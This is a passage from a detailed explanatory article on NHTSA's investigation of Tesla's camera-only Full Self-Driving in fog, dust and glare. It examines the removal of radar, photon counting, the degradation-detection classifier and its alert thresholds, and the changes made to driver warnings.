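| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.25% |
| 150 m | 1% | 0.01% |

Because the decline is exponential, a vehicle can go from nearly invisible to fairly clear over a short distance. At 65 mph, a car goes from 100 to 50 metres away from a stopped vehicle in about 1.7 seconds.

Unlike scattered glare, fog also reduces the difference in photon count between the car and its background. In the thinner fog in the table, that difference falls from 500 photons to 25 at 100 metres, which is less than the noise of about 32, even though the contrast is 2.5%, the same as in the scattered sunlight. Averaging over many pixels and several images can recover some of the difference, so detection doesn't stop at a fixed distance, but each further metre of fog removes another share of what is left.

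Dust follows the same law but is rarely spread as evenly. Visibility depends on the total amount of scattering between the camera and the object, so a dense cloud 20 metres thick with a β of 0.15 hides a vehicle behind it as well as 100 metres of the thinner fog would. A camera can therefore have a sharp view of the road in front of the cloud while the vehicle behind it is invisible, which makes it harder for software to judge whether the image is usable.

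The formula gives the contrast that reaches the camera, but not how much contrast FSD needs. The 5% level is a convention for how far people can see, and a network might do better or worse depending on how many foggy images it was trained on. No public document in the investigation gives the distance at which FSD can detect a vehicle in fog, dust or glare. If Tesla has no such figures to give NHTSA, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to differ from performance in clear, well-lit conditions.

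Tesla has been less cautious in its marketing. It wrote on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and NHTSA asked it to assess the accuracy of that statement, among others. In a true whiteout, nothing ahead has any contrast, so no passive camera could detect a stopped car in time.

### How radar and lidar fare

Radar sends out radio waves and times their echoes, so the sun's position hardly affects it. Fog also has little effect, because its droplets are much smaller than the radar's wavelength and scatter little of the signal. Fortune (2016) quoted Musk as saying that Tesla's radar has a wavelength of 3.9 millimetres, while a typical fog droplet is about a hundredth of a millimetre across. The droplets scatter visible light strongly because its wavelength is far shorter than their width. Heavy rain affects radar more, since raindrops can be a millimetre or more across.

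Lidar does the same with laser pulses, and its wavelength is close to that of visible light. Fog, dust, rain and snow impair it, though *Upgraded Radar Can Enable Self-Driving Cars to See Clearly*, a UC San Diego press release, overstates the problem by describing lidar as unable to see in them. A pulse has to travel out and back, so fog weakens it twice. In the thinner fog above, a vehicle 50 metres away would return about 5% of the light it would in clear air. Lidar can register faint echoes, but it also receives echoes from the droplets. It has an advantage in glare because it supplies its own light and can filter out most other wavelengths.

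Radar gives a coarse and sometimes misleading picture, as Tesla explained in *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a blog post from when it was expanding its use of radar. Metal reflects radio waves like a mirror, while wood and painted plastic are nearly transparent to them. The concave bottom of a discarded drink can may look like a large obstacle. When a car approaches a bridge or an overhead sign on a rise, the radar echo can suggest that the car is about to hit something solid.

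Radar is most useful for following a moving vehicle, whose speed it can measure directly. It is less reliable for a stopped vehicle, which may look like a bridge or a sign in the radar signal. The Toyota in the Arizona crash had stopped. The radar in a typical Tesla from a few years earlier might have detected it through the glare, but the software would still have had to treat that signal as reliable enough to brake.

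### The vehicles FSD lost or never found

NHTSA found that FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path" in "each of these crashes", which refers only to the additional crashes it found through Tesla's responses, not to all nine.

In both March 2026 memos, "these" most naturally refers to the additional crashes, which are the ones just mentioned. The broader reading is more tempting in the opening memo, where the passage comes straight after the general description of the crashes that ODI had reviewed. In the closing memo, the passage comes before that description.

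ODI did not list these crashes or say how many there were, but its use of the plural means at least two. If ODI counted all of them among the nine, there are at most five, since four were already in the case when it opened. They could be the two crashes without public report numbers, all five that ODI added later, or some other group of those five. The same failure may well have happened in some of the original four, but NHTSA has not said so.

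"Lost track of" and "never detected" also describe different failures. When FSD loses a vehicle it was following, visibility has usually worsened, perhaps because the road has turned towards the sun or the vehicle ahead has thrown up dust. Uniform fog is different, because the vehicle ahead becomes clearer as the Tesla approaches. A vehicle that FSD never detects was probably hidden when it first came within range and stayed hidden, or became visible too late for the software to identify it. NHTSA has not published how many crashes involved each failure, or whether the lead vehicles were moving.

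The two failures may need different remedies. If FSD has tracked a vehicle 40 metres ahead for a minute and it suddenly disappears from the camera view, the vehicle is probably still there, and software could treat the disappearance as a reason for caution. If FSD never detected the vehicle, the software has no such clue, and an independent sensor would be more valuable.

### How Tesla came to drop radar

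Tesla put radar in all its cars from October 2014, at first to supplement the camera. On 7 May 2016, the driver Joshua Brown died when Autopilot failed to detect a tractor-trailer, the first fatality of its kind. Musk then announced plans to get more from the existing radar. By that September, Tesla had concluded that radar could be a primary sensor and that the car could brake based on radar data without confirmation from the camera.

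Tesla tried to reduce false alarms by collecting six times as many radar objects from the same hardware and comparing snapshots taken every tenth of a second. If several customers' cars passed safely under a sign that registered on radar as an obstacle, Tesla planned to add the sign to a list of objects to ignore. Cars would brake gently at first and use full force only when the system was about 99.99% certain of a collision. Tesla wrote that the car should then brake correctly almost every time, even if a UFO landed on the motorway in zero visibility.

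Tesla reversed course less than five years later, announcing in May 2021 that new cars would no longer have radar. Soon afterwards it began disabling the radar in cars already on the road. According to InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*, a summary of a *Washington Post* investigation, several engineers worried that crashes would increase if raindrops or bright sunlight obscured the cameras. Former employees told the *Post* that some engineers were "aghast" and asked a trusted former executive how to talk Musk out of it, but Musk overruled them.

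These accounts come from anonymous former employees. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, told the *Post* that radar had helped to detect objects ahead and that its removal was a big part of Tesla's difficulties, but "not the sole reason", as Futurism reported. Still, the engineers' reported worry about sunlight closely resembles what NHTSA is now investigating.

InsideEVs noted that Tesla disabled the radars in its older cars, so FSD uses only cameras even in a car built with radar. The 2019 Model 3 in one of the nine crashes may therefore have had a radar that FSD no longer used but that could have detected a vehicle through glare or fog.

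### "Radar Saves Us"

NHTSA has seen internal Tesla material about the limits of cameras. NHTSA wrote in the closing memo that its findings include information on the limitations of a vision-only system and on updates Tesla made in response to known crashes, but it did not publish the details. Four months later, the July letter gave the title of one document Tesla had submitted, "Radar Saves Us".

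The document's contents, author and date are not public. NHTSA said it appeared "particularly relevant" to design changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. NHTSA also connected those limits to the conditions in each of the nine crashes. It asked Tesla for the related records and for an explanation of how the document bears on changes in the software.

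Electrek, which openly criticizes Tesla's decision, argues that the document almost certainly contains an analysis showing that radar detects what cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess, since Tesla submitted it in response to an NHTSA letter about how FSD performs in poor visibility. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) asked for tests, studies and software changes related to the suspected defect.

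But the title is weak evidence of what the document concludes. An engineer might have written it to argue for keeping radar, or to test that argument and reject it. It might cover a few incidents in which radar prevented a crash and leave out those in which it caused needless braking. If Tesla wrote it before May 2021, it might show that the company knew of a specific danger when it removed the sensor. If Tesla wrote it later, it might be a comparison made while the company was fixing the camera-only system.

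Tesla may never have to make the material public. Its December 2024 confidentiality request asked for secrecy "in perpetuity", arguing that competitors could use the material and that hostile people could use it to smear the brand.

Tesla's response to the July letter may provide more direct evidence than this document. The letter's questions about sensors and their range go back to 2020, before Tesla removed radar, so a full response would make it possible to compare the company's own figures for radar and cameras.

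### Are cameras enough?

Musk's best-known argument is that people drive with their eyes and brains, so a car should be able to drive with cameras and a neural network. Human driving does show that light carries enough information for ordinary conditions. The argument is weaker for fog and low sun, because people crash in those conditions too, as two other vehicles had done on Interstate 17 before the Tesla arrived. People can also lower a visor, shift their heads or decide to slow down. Tesla could reply that software might still be safer overall with no better view than a person has, because it never gets tired and watches several directions at once, but this would not help the driver of a car that can't detect the vehicle ahead in glare.

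Musk also argues that sensors can conflict. In a post quoted by Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he wrote that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the ratio of signal to noise. If the radar reports an obstacle where the camera shows an open road, the software has to choose which to rely on. It may brake for a bridge if it relies on the radar, but the radar is useless if it always relies on the camera.

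Critics sometimes underrate this argument. Tesla had described the problem in detail while it was still enthusiastic about radar, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway for no reason can cause a crash. Cost alone also cannot explain the decision, because disabling the radar in cars already sold saves Tesla no money on hardware.

The critics' best answer is that a conflict between the sensors is useful information. If the radar detects something solid and the camera shows only glare, there is good reason for the car to slow down and alert the driver. Without radar, the car loses that warning, even though the obstacle may still be there. But to weigh the two sensors properly, the software has to detect when the camera is less reliable. NHTSA suspects that FSD lacks a similar ability, so adding radar to a car that cannot recognise a bad image would solve only part of the problem.

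Evidence on the effects of removing radar is mixed. Some of the *Post*'s interviewees blamed the lack of radar for a rise in "phantom braking", in which cars slow sharply for no apparent reason, and the newspaper found that reports of it to NHTSA had surged, according to Gizmodo. If the interviewees were right, removing radar did not eliminate the false alarms as intended. But Tesla was giving FSD to many more drivers at the time, which would also have produced more reports, and NHTSA eventually closed what appears to be the resulting investigation because of the low hazard.

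Critics also point out that radar has improved. In messages to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, Musk conceded that vision with high-resolution radar "would be better than pure vision", but wrote that no such radar existed. Lambert replied with examples, and Electrek reports that Musk did not respond to them. InsideEVs had reported in 2023 that new Teslas with Hardware 4 would have a high-resolution radar, but in 2026 NHTSA still described FSD as relying exclusively on cameras.

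Radar cannot read painted lane markings or the colour of a traffic light, so even a very good one would not let FSD drive normally in dense fog. It could still warn that something solid is ahead. Companies that want a car to drive without supervision have generally combined several kinds of sensor. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, describes how Waymo's robotaxis use a spinning lidar on the roof and radar around the body to build a three-dimensional model of the street. Musk objects to Waymo's approach mainly because of the price. On an investor call in April 2025, he estimated that a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo. Price is a fair objection to a full set of lidars, but a weaker one to the single forward radar that Tesla used to fit as standard.

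### Direct photon counting

On the same call, Wells Fargo analyst Colin Langan asked Musk how Tesla would deal with sun glare, fog and dust. Musk answered that glare does not blind the camera because Tesla uses "direct photon count". According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he said that an ordinary image signal processor washes out a picture taken towards the sun and adds noise, and that Tesla had made a breakthrough "some time ago" by bypassing it. He said a car could now drive "pretty much straight at the sun" and that its view in fog was probably slightly better than the average person's. He did not address dust.

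From Musk's description, the neural network seems to receive the sensor's raw readings instead of a finished picture. That would be a change in processing, although the name suggests a new kind of sensor that registers photons one at a time.

That could help considerably with the veil of scattered sunlight. The two pixels in the earlier example read 20,000 and 19,500. If a crude processor squeezed a range of 200,000 photons into 256 equal shades, each shade would cover nearly 800 photons, so the difference of 500 could disappear. Real processors are more sophisticated, but they also discard fine differences to make a picture look right. A network that uses the raw numbers could still detect the car. The same approach could preserve detail in deep shadow, which makes Musk's claim about driving at night plausible as well.

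It cannot recover a vehicle behind saturated pixels, because the raw reading there is the maximum. It also cannot remove the noise that the scattered light adds. Musk's answer was too strong if he meant that glare no longer matters. It would be more defensible to say that the camera can now work in much worse glare than before.

On 22 July 2025, Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on direct photon counting that included data from low-visibility situations, as Tesla disclosed when it asked NHTSA to keep the presentation confidential. A year later, the agency still asked basic questions about photon counting: which hardware and FSD versions had it active, which could use it and which would get it later. It also asked whether each car in a relevant crash had it, and whether it would have improved detection.

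NHTSA admitted in March that it did not know which vehicles had "the update," but it is unclear which update it meant. In the opening memo, the phrase refers to the update to the degradation detection system. In the closing memo, the same sentence directly follows a description of direct photon counting, so it could mean either. NHTSA's July questions are better evidence that it still did not know how widely Tesla had deployed photon counting. Musk's "some time ago" is vague enough that some of the nine cars may already have had photon counting when they crashed.

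### New cameras and the limits of both changes

A year after his first question, the Wells Fargo analyst asked whether the glare solution had required retrofitting the cameras and whether Tesla had fully deployed it. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president for vehicle engineering, answered that "we did change the cameras some months ago" and that NHTSA's filing referred to older vehicles, according to EVWire's transcript.

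Bloomberg reported, in Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, that Tesla had changed the cameras "on older vehicles", but Moravy's words do not support this. He more likely meant that recently built cars have new cameras and that NHTSA is investigating cars without them. MarketBeat attributes the remark to Musk but reports the change of cameras and the reference to older vehicles as separate points. On the same call, Musk described replacing the cameras and computers in Hardware 3 cars as a future programme that would need small factories in major cities. That would be odd if Tesla had already replaced the cameras across its older fleet.

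Moravy did not say what had changed. A few months earlier, a researcher who examines Tesla's software had found a reference to an unfamiliar sensor called IMX00N, which Electrek thought might replace or supplement the one in Hardware 4 cars. This may be the camera Moravy meant, but its specifications were unknown.

New cameras can help with problems that software cannot fix. Pixels that hold more charge take longer to saturate, and a better lens coating scatters less sunlight. Electrek lists an anti-glare coating and active heaters among Hardware 4's improvements. The heaters clear condensation and ice from the glass in front of the camera but have no effect on fog over the road.

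Direct photon counting and better cameras make better use of the light that reaches the car, but they cannot restore light that fog or dust has scattered away. A camera system would need roughly a hundred times as much light to reduce the relative noise enough to detect a contrast ten times fainter. In the thinner fog in the table, with a β of 0.03, that tenfold improvement would let it detect the same vehicle about 77 metres further away. In fog or dust with a β of 0.1, the gain would be only 23 metres, which a car at 65 mph covers in less than a second.

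## How the car is meant to notice that it cannot see

Better cameras and processing extend the range at which FSD can detect a vehicle in fog or dust, but the gain is limited. Beyond that range, the car can be safe only if its software detects that visibility is poor and involves the driver. The degradation detection system is meant to do this.

Tesla has not published a description of the system, but its general form is fairly clear from NHTSA's questions, Tesla's disclosures about related features, and research on the same problem.

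### From an image to a decision

A degradation detector is a classifier, a program that here sorts camera images into two classes, usable and degraded. It gives each view a score, say between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning that the view is more likely to be degraded. The car drives on as before while the score is below a set threshold, and warns the driver or hands over control when the score rises above it. A designer can also set several thresholds, so that the car slows down at a middling score and hands over at a high one.

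The software can compute the score by measuring the image directly, for example by checking how much fine texture is left or how many pixels have saturated. Engineers can also train a neural network to produce the score, using images that people have labelled as clear or degraded. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that runs alongside the perception software and predicts from the current conditions whether that software's output is trustworthy. Engineers can read the monitor's rules to check why it flagged a particular stretch of road, which is much harder to do with a neural network.

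Another method is to run several detection models on the same scene and see how much their results vary. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) did this and found that, of the weather factors, fog density and the height of the sun affected detection most. But the models' results also varied in perfect weather, when a parked vehicle partly hid a stop sign. Disagreement is therefore a good reason for caution, but it does not establish that reduced visibility is the problem.

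Snow or mud on the lens is probably the easiest degradation to detect, because it stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves. Fog and dust are part of the scene, so a camera can record them accurately and still show very little. Many harmless views, such as a white wall or an overcast sky, look almost as blank.

### What is known about Tesla's version

In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA named two updates, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asked Tesla how large the training, validation and test datasets were and how many examples showed fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asked for the classification threshold, the counts of correct and incorrect results, and ten randomly selected examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe.

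These are questions about a trained classifier with a cutoff. NHTSA had already read Tesla's confidential answers from the first stage of the investigation, so it presumably had reason to phrase them this way. Elsewhere in the letter, it referred to the "confidence value" that triggers an alert.

The word "legacy" suggests that the Ranker replaced or supplemented the older failsafe. In machine learning, a ranker is usually a model that puts items in order, so this one might order views by clarity and apply a cutoff. Tesla may use the name for something else.

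None of the figures is public, and no redacted version of Tesla's answers about the two failsafes had appeared by early December 2026.

Tesla's recall notice *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection* refers to "the neural network responsible for detecting blindness". On some cars with the newer Hardware 4 computer, this network did not run on the door-pillar cameras unless the owner had FSD switched on. Drivers using the simpler Autosteer functions therefore got no alert if something blocked one of those cameras, which broke a United Nations rule. Tesla argued that the risk was small because other cameras cover much of the same area. The fault did not affect FSD itself, but it shows that a detector can fail because the software never runs it.

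Tesla has also used a blockage detector other than the neural network, according to a change log in NHTSA's public file on Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets an owner call the car across a car park with a phone. Summon had a "supplemental" detector based on OpenCV, a widely used library of image-processing routines. In January 2025 Tesla turned that detector off indoors, in tunnels and in front of closed garage doors, because other methods worked better there. A detector can mistake a blank surface, such as a closed garage door, for a blocked camera.

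NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in snowy car parks in which the software failed to detect snow partly or fully covering the forward cameras. The cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. The obstruction was visible in the camera stream on the owners' phones, but neither owner stopped the car. Tesla later made the front camera's visibility checks stricter, and NHTSA closed the case in April 2026 because incidents were few and minor. The crashes show that a Tesla blockage detector can miss an obstruction that a person could see, but they are weak evidence about FSD in fog at highway speed because the cars were moving slowly and the snow was on the cameras.

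### No detection, or detection too late

According to NHTSA, in the crashes it reviewed, the system failed to detect that its view was degraded, alerted the driver too late, or both.

The same alert threshold could cause a late detection in one crash and a complete miss in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car drives into thickening dust and the detector's score rises evenly from 0 to 1 over four seconds. A threshold of 0.5 would trigger an alert after two seconds, and a threshold of 0.9 after 3.6 seconds. At 65 mph, the car covers about 46 metres in between. If the dust is a little thinner and the score peaks at 0.8, the higher threshold never triggers an alert.

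Filtering adds to the delay. A single odd image can briefly raise the score, so a designer may require the score to stay above the threshold for about a second before the system reacts. This prevents flickering alerts, but the driver loses a second that could have been spent braking.

The software may also have detected the problem promptly without alerting the driver. When NHTSA asked Tesla to count the visibility alerts before each crash, the agency listed "non-driver facing" alerts as a separate type, which suggests that some alerts may only go into the car's records. If that happened, a different repair would be needed, because the detector would have worked.

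To separate these cases, NHTSA asked Tesla how long the system took to recognise an obscurity after it first came into view, and how long it then took to issue any alert. A long delay before recognition would point to the detector, while a long delay between recognition and alert would point to the rules for alerting. NHTSA also asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

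### Why software can be confident with a poor view

An object detector usually attaches a confidence score to every object it reports. Using a drop in these scores to decide when to warn the driver has two problems.

A network learns its confidence scores from training images, and those scores won't necessarily fall when it processes an image unlike the ones it trained on. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) notes that a detector may keep producing high-confidence results from a badly degraded image, delaying any fallback until the car is already in an unsafe state.

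The other, more basic problem is that the network gives no confidence score for a vehicle it does not detect. A road hidden by glare can therefore produce the same output as an empty road, with no vehicles detected and no low score to suggest that visibility is poor.

Researchers measure the first problem with the expected calibration error. They sort a detector's results into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its results that were correct:

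ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of results in group b and N is the total number of results. If a detector reports 100 vehicles with 90% confidence and 70 of those detections are correct, the gap for that group is 0.2. A perfectly calibrated detector has an error of zero.

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) applied this measure to several detectors. Faster R-CNN, an established design that first proposes regions of an image and then classifies them, had an error of 0.20 in clear weather and 0.28 in rain. Another detector's error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night and stayed above 0.53 in all the adverse conditions. The YOLO detectors, which are lighter and work in a single step, had low error in all conditions.

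So poor calibration in bad weather is common but not inevitable, and Tesla's network could resemble either group. The calibration measure does not distinguish a detector that is too confident from one that is too cautious. It also usually covers only the objects that a detector reports, so a YOLO model could be well calibrated in fog and still miss most of the cars.

Missed objects do seem to be the main problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a detector on one collection of road images and tested it on another. At the threshold they chose, most of its errors were missed objects. In a second experiment, researchers recalibrated a detector for foggy street scenes. Its confidence scores became more accurate, but it still located objects less well than in clear air.

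Both groups of researchers set their thresholds once, using images like those in the training data, and then applied them to different conditions. The review concludes that neither method guarantees a particular miss rate in those conditions. The same risk applies to a degradation detector. If Tesla trained its detector on thousands of clips of glare and only a few of airborne dust, a good overall result could hide a poor one for dust. NHTSA has requested the number of examples of each condition, which would show such an imbalance.

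One response is to judge the image separately from the objects in it, as the camera reliability monitor mentioned above does. It scores a healthy image near 1 and a critical one near 0. It is based on the idea that fog, glare and other degradations leave characteristic patterns of uncertainty before detection visibly fails. The monitor also worked on real photographs of fog, rain and snow without retraining, and did better than general measures of image quality. But that test is a poor guide to how it would perform in low sun, which probably caused the worst of the nine crashes.

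*Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested a simpler detector on driving scenes with artificial glare, fog and rain. It flagged the glare and the fog but not the rain, because rain streaks leave the fine texture of the image intact. This was the right behaviour, since the rain did not change how often the driving models in the study crashed. The detector took a median of 92 milliseconds per image on one processor core, during which a car at 65 mph travels less than three metres.

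Computing power is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but real dust may be. The study generated its fog with a simple exponential formula like the one given earlier, whereas a cloud thrown up by a lorry has edges, gaps and a clear road in front of it.

Labeling training images as clear or degraded is also difficult. A person may mark a hazy clip as clear because they can see the car ahead, but if FSD cannot find that car, the label is wrong for this purpose. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility depends on whether the software can classify what is ahead, so the most useful labels would come from checking FSD's results against what was on the road.

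### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Even a well-trained detector makes mistakes, and its threshold determines which kind it makes more often. In this invented example, a fleet of cars records 10,000 one-minute windows of driving, and the view is degraded in 50 of them. At a lower threshold, the detector catches 90% of the degraded windows and raises a false alarm in 2% of the clear ones. At a higher threshold, it catches 60% and raises a false alarm in 0.2%.

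| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded windows caught | 45 | 30 |
| Degraded windows missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 199 | 20 |
| Clear windows with no alarm | 9,751 | 9,930 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 18% | 60% |
| Share of all windows classified correctly | 98.0% | 99.6% |

The lower threshold produces more than four false alarms for every true one, even though its false alarm rate is only 2%, because clear windows outnumber degraded ones by 199 to 1. The 10,000 minutes come to about 167 hours of driving, so drivers would get a false alarm roughly every 50 minutes, and many would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

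With the higher threshold, the detector raises a false alarm about once every eight hours, and most of its alarms are correct. It raises 179 fewer false alarms than before, but it misses 20 degraded windows instead of 5. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Most misses will be harmless, because there is usually no stopped car in the fog, but the others may kill someone.

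The last row of the table, overall accuracy, is the most misleading. A detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.5%, better than the lower threshold and almost as good as the higher one. A claim that a detector is "99% accurate" therefore means very little when degraded views are rare. This is why NHTSA asked for separate counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives.

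Tesla can partly escape the trade-off by improving the detector. Better labels or more examples of dust might let it catch 90% of degraded views with a false alarm rate of 0.2%. Tesla can also treat different scenes differently, as it did when it turned off Summon's extra detector in tunnels. In the change log, it justified this with "better precision/recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of degraded views that the detector catches. Moving the threshold usually improves one at the expense of the other, so improving both is a real gain.

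NHTSA wrote that Tesla often uses "regressions" as a metric in its internal documents, and asked the company to define the term and say whether the definition had changed. In software engineering, a regression normally means that a new version does something worse than the old one. A new version of FSD could drive better overall but be worse at recognising glare, and a change of definition could make the decline hard to trace.

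NHTSA also asked whether Tesla had adjusted either failsafe's threshold because of direct photon counting. If photon counting changed the images that reach the detector, a threshold tuned on the old images might no longer suit the new ones.

### The pressure from false braking

If the car slows down when its software detects poor visibility, a false detection on a clear road causes needless braking. In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla to list every change since 1 April 2023 that reduced false detections related to reduced visibility, and the false braking or slowing associated with them. For each change, it asked for the technical approach, such as "threshold tuning", and the effect on missed detections.

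The request may also cover false detections of obstacles, such as mistaking a patch of glare for a vehicle. This is a different error with a similar trade-off, since software that needs stronger evidence before it brakes will brake less often for both shadows and half-hidden cars.

NHTSA did not say that Tesla had made such a change at the expense of safety. But the period it asked about begins almost eight months before the fatal crash in Arizona, so Tesla's answer should show whether it had made the software less sensitive in the months before the crash. NHTSA gave Tesla extra time for this request to find the studies that support the effectiveness of the changes.

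The letter went out on the day NHTSA announced the end of its investigation into unexpected braking. NHTSA's closing memo, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), is dated three days earlier and covers about 25,900 incidents, excluding duplicates, in Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Typically, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no obstacle in the lane ahead. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA found no collisions.

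In February and March 2022, Tesla released two firmware updates that targeted the unexpected slowing. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Publicity probably explains part of this pattern, because complaints had tended to come in when the problem was in the news. NHTSA found that some of Tesla's data matched the timing of the switch from radar to cameras alone.

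The fall in reports is good news for drivers, but the memo does not give the number of real hazards the software missed before and after the updates. It also does not link the updates to the degradation detection system, and the updates came before the period NHTSA asked about in July. There is no public evidence that the phantom-braking fix caused any of the nine crashes.

Still, the two cases show how uneven the feedback to Tesla's engineers must be. A driver feels it at once when the car brakes for a shadow, and may well complain, but has no idea that anything went wrong when the detector misses an empty bank of fog. Thousands of owners reported false braking that caused no crashes, while no owner complaint led NHTSA to any of the nine crashes in poor visibility. A company that tuned its software mainly by complaints would tend to raise the threshold, and would learn of the extra misses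 only from the crashes.

### The update that began in June 2024

Tesla began updating the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the Arizona crash. The timing seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but the exact date may not mean much. Engineers may have already spent weeks studying the crash before someone opened a work ticket that day.

Story had died seven months earlier. The date when Tesla's engineers first looked at the data from the car is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they were slow to learn of the problem or slow to act on it.

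The Vision Failsafe Ranker is an obvious candidate for the June 2024 update, but NHTSA has not said that they are the same. In July 2026 NHTSA asked whether each car in a relevant crash had the Ranker installed, which suggests that some cars had it and others didn't. Other changes could matter too. The December 2024 release notes for FSD version 13.2.1 mention improved camera cleaning and better handling of obstructions, which NHTSA also asked about.

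### What "may have affected 3 of the 9" concedes

The figure of three comes from Tesla's own analysis of what the update would have done if the cars had been running it at the time.

Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* treats this as an admission. It reports that Tesla "conceded" an effect in only three cases and infers that even Tesla accepts its fix would not have helped in most of the crashes. That may be right, but it goes further than the memo. The word "only" is Electrek's, and the memo's sentence is NHTSA's summary of an analysis the public cannot read.

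The phrase implies that the older system could have performed better in at least three crashes. If a software update could have changed what happened, the cameras in those cars were probably supplying enough information for a better detector to recognize the reduced visibility.

The phrase is not an admission that the update would have prevented the three crashes. "Affected" could mean that the driver would have had a warning five seconds before impact, or half a second before, or that the car would have slowed a little and hit the same vehicle less hard. "May" allows for the possibility that nothing would have changed.

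It is less clear how the update would have affected the other six crashes. The natural reading is that Tesla reviewed them and found that it would have made no difference, but Tesla may have lacked the data to run the new software on some of them. In some cases, the detector may also have worked and the problem may have been the alert, which this update might not have changed.

Tesla had reasons to avoid reporting either a high or a low number of crashes that the update would have changed. Telling NHTSA that it would have changed all nine would have come close to admitting that every car without the update was defective. Reporting a low number would have avoided that, but made the update look like a weak remedy. These incentives are a reason for some caution about the analysis, even if the engineers did it in good faith.

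Three out of nine also isn't the detector's catch rate. NHTSA selected these crashes because the system seemed to have failed in them, so they are hard cases. In the invented example, the lower threshold missed 5 of 50 degraded windows. An update that caught a third of those misses would raise the catch rate from 90% to about 93%, a useful improvement. If the old system had missed 20 of 50, the same update would raise the rate from 60% to about 73%, and the system would still miss more than a quarter of degraded windows. We can't tell from the three crashes which of these rates is closer to the real one.

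### Doubts about the updated system

NHTSA wrote in its opening memo that the data raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated", although it did not know which cars had the update. That is odd, because people normally judge an update by how cars with it perform.

NHTSA may have been reasoning from Tesla's analysis. If the update would have made no difference in six of the nine crashes, the updated system has the same weakness in those conditions. NHTSA may also have found reasons for doubt in the technical documents that Tesla submitted in confidence. A crash in a car that had the update would be stronger evidence, but NHTSA has not identified one. The phrase "had it been installed on the vehicles at the time" suggests that at least the cars in the other three crashes did not have it.

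In the memo that closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA expressed concern about FSD in general and did not mention the system "as later updated". That phrase appears in the other memo, where NHTSA described the work to come, so it looks more like a reason to investigate than a result.

That work includes finding out which cars have received the update and the "scope of compatible vehicles". Compatibility could turn out to matter more. If the new detector needs a newer computer or camera, Tesla cannot fix older cars with a software update, and some of the 3.2 million vehicles in the investigation would keep the original system.

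## The warning and the time it leaves the driver

Recognising that the cameras are impaired helps only if the car then alerts the driver in time. NHTSA has not said how many seconds of warning a driver needs. Simple physics gives a minimum, and research on drivers using automation suggests that many people need more.

### From obstruction to braking

NHTSA asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction, to alert the driver, and to decide whether FSD should stay engaged. It also asked how long after the alert FSD disengages, if it does. The driver's response time adds to these delays.

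The time between the last visibility alert and the impact could be misleading on its own. If the last alert came one second before a crash, it may have been the only one or the fifth in a minute. If it came ten minutes before, a smear that the wipers had since removed may have triggered it. NHTSA also requested the full count of alerts during the drive, which would help to distinguish these cases.

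The designer faces a difficult choice about how long FSD should stay engaged after the alert. If it disengages immediately, the driver has to take the wheel and assess the road at the same time. If it stays engaged for a few more seconds, it can keep the car in its lane while the driver assesses the road, but it is then steering with cameras that the software has just flagged as unreliable.

### What the driver sees and hears

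*Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of Tesla's Model S manual for the Netherlands, describes a mild and a serious response to a blocked camera. In the mild case, an alert appears on the touchscreen and FSD may continue with "degraded" performance. In the serious case, FSD disengages, an alert appears on the instrument panel, a chime sounds, and the driver must take over the steering immediately. Wording and behaviour may differ in American cars.

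Glare seems to count as a blocked view. The British edition of Tesla's *Self-Driving Limitations and Warnings* says a message will appear if a camera is "obstructed or blinded". Tesla's *Troubleshooting Alerts* for American owners describes a message headed "Reduced front camera visibility", which appears when outside conditions block or blind a front camera. That entry covers cruise control and Autosteer, Tesla's simpler lane-keeping feature, and says both are unavailable until the view improves.

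In these descriptions, Tesla does not give owners a threshold for the alert or say how long FSD will keep driving after a mild one. A driver who sees "degraded" on the screen has to guess whether the car's detection range has dropped slightly or the car can no longer detect a stopped lorry.

A driver looking at the road may also miss a silent message because of where it appears. The Model 3 and Model Y have only a touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, without the instrument panel that the Model S has behind the steering wheel. All four crashes in which the model is known involved a Model 3 or Model Y.

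### The alert that lost its chime

In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA described the change in the July letter and asked why Tesla had made it, what metrics Tesla had used and whether anyone had tested how it affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

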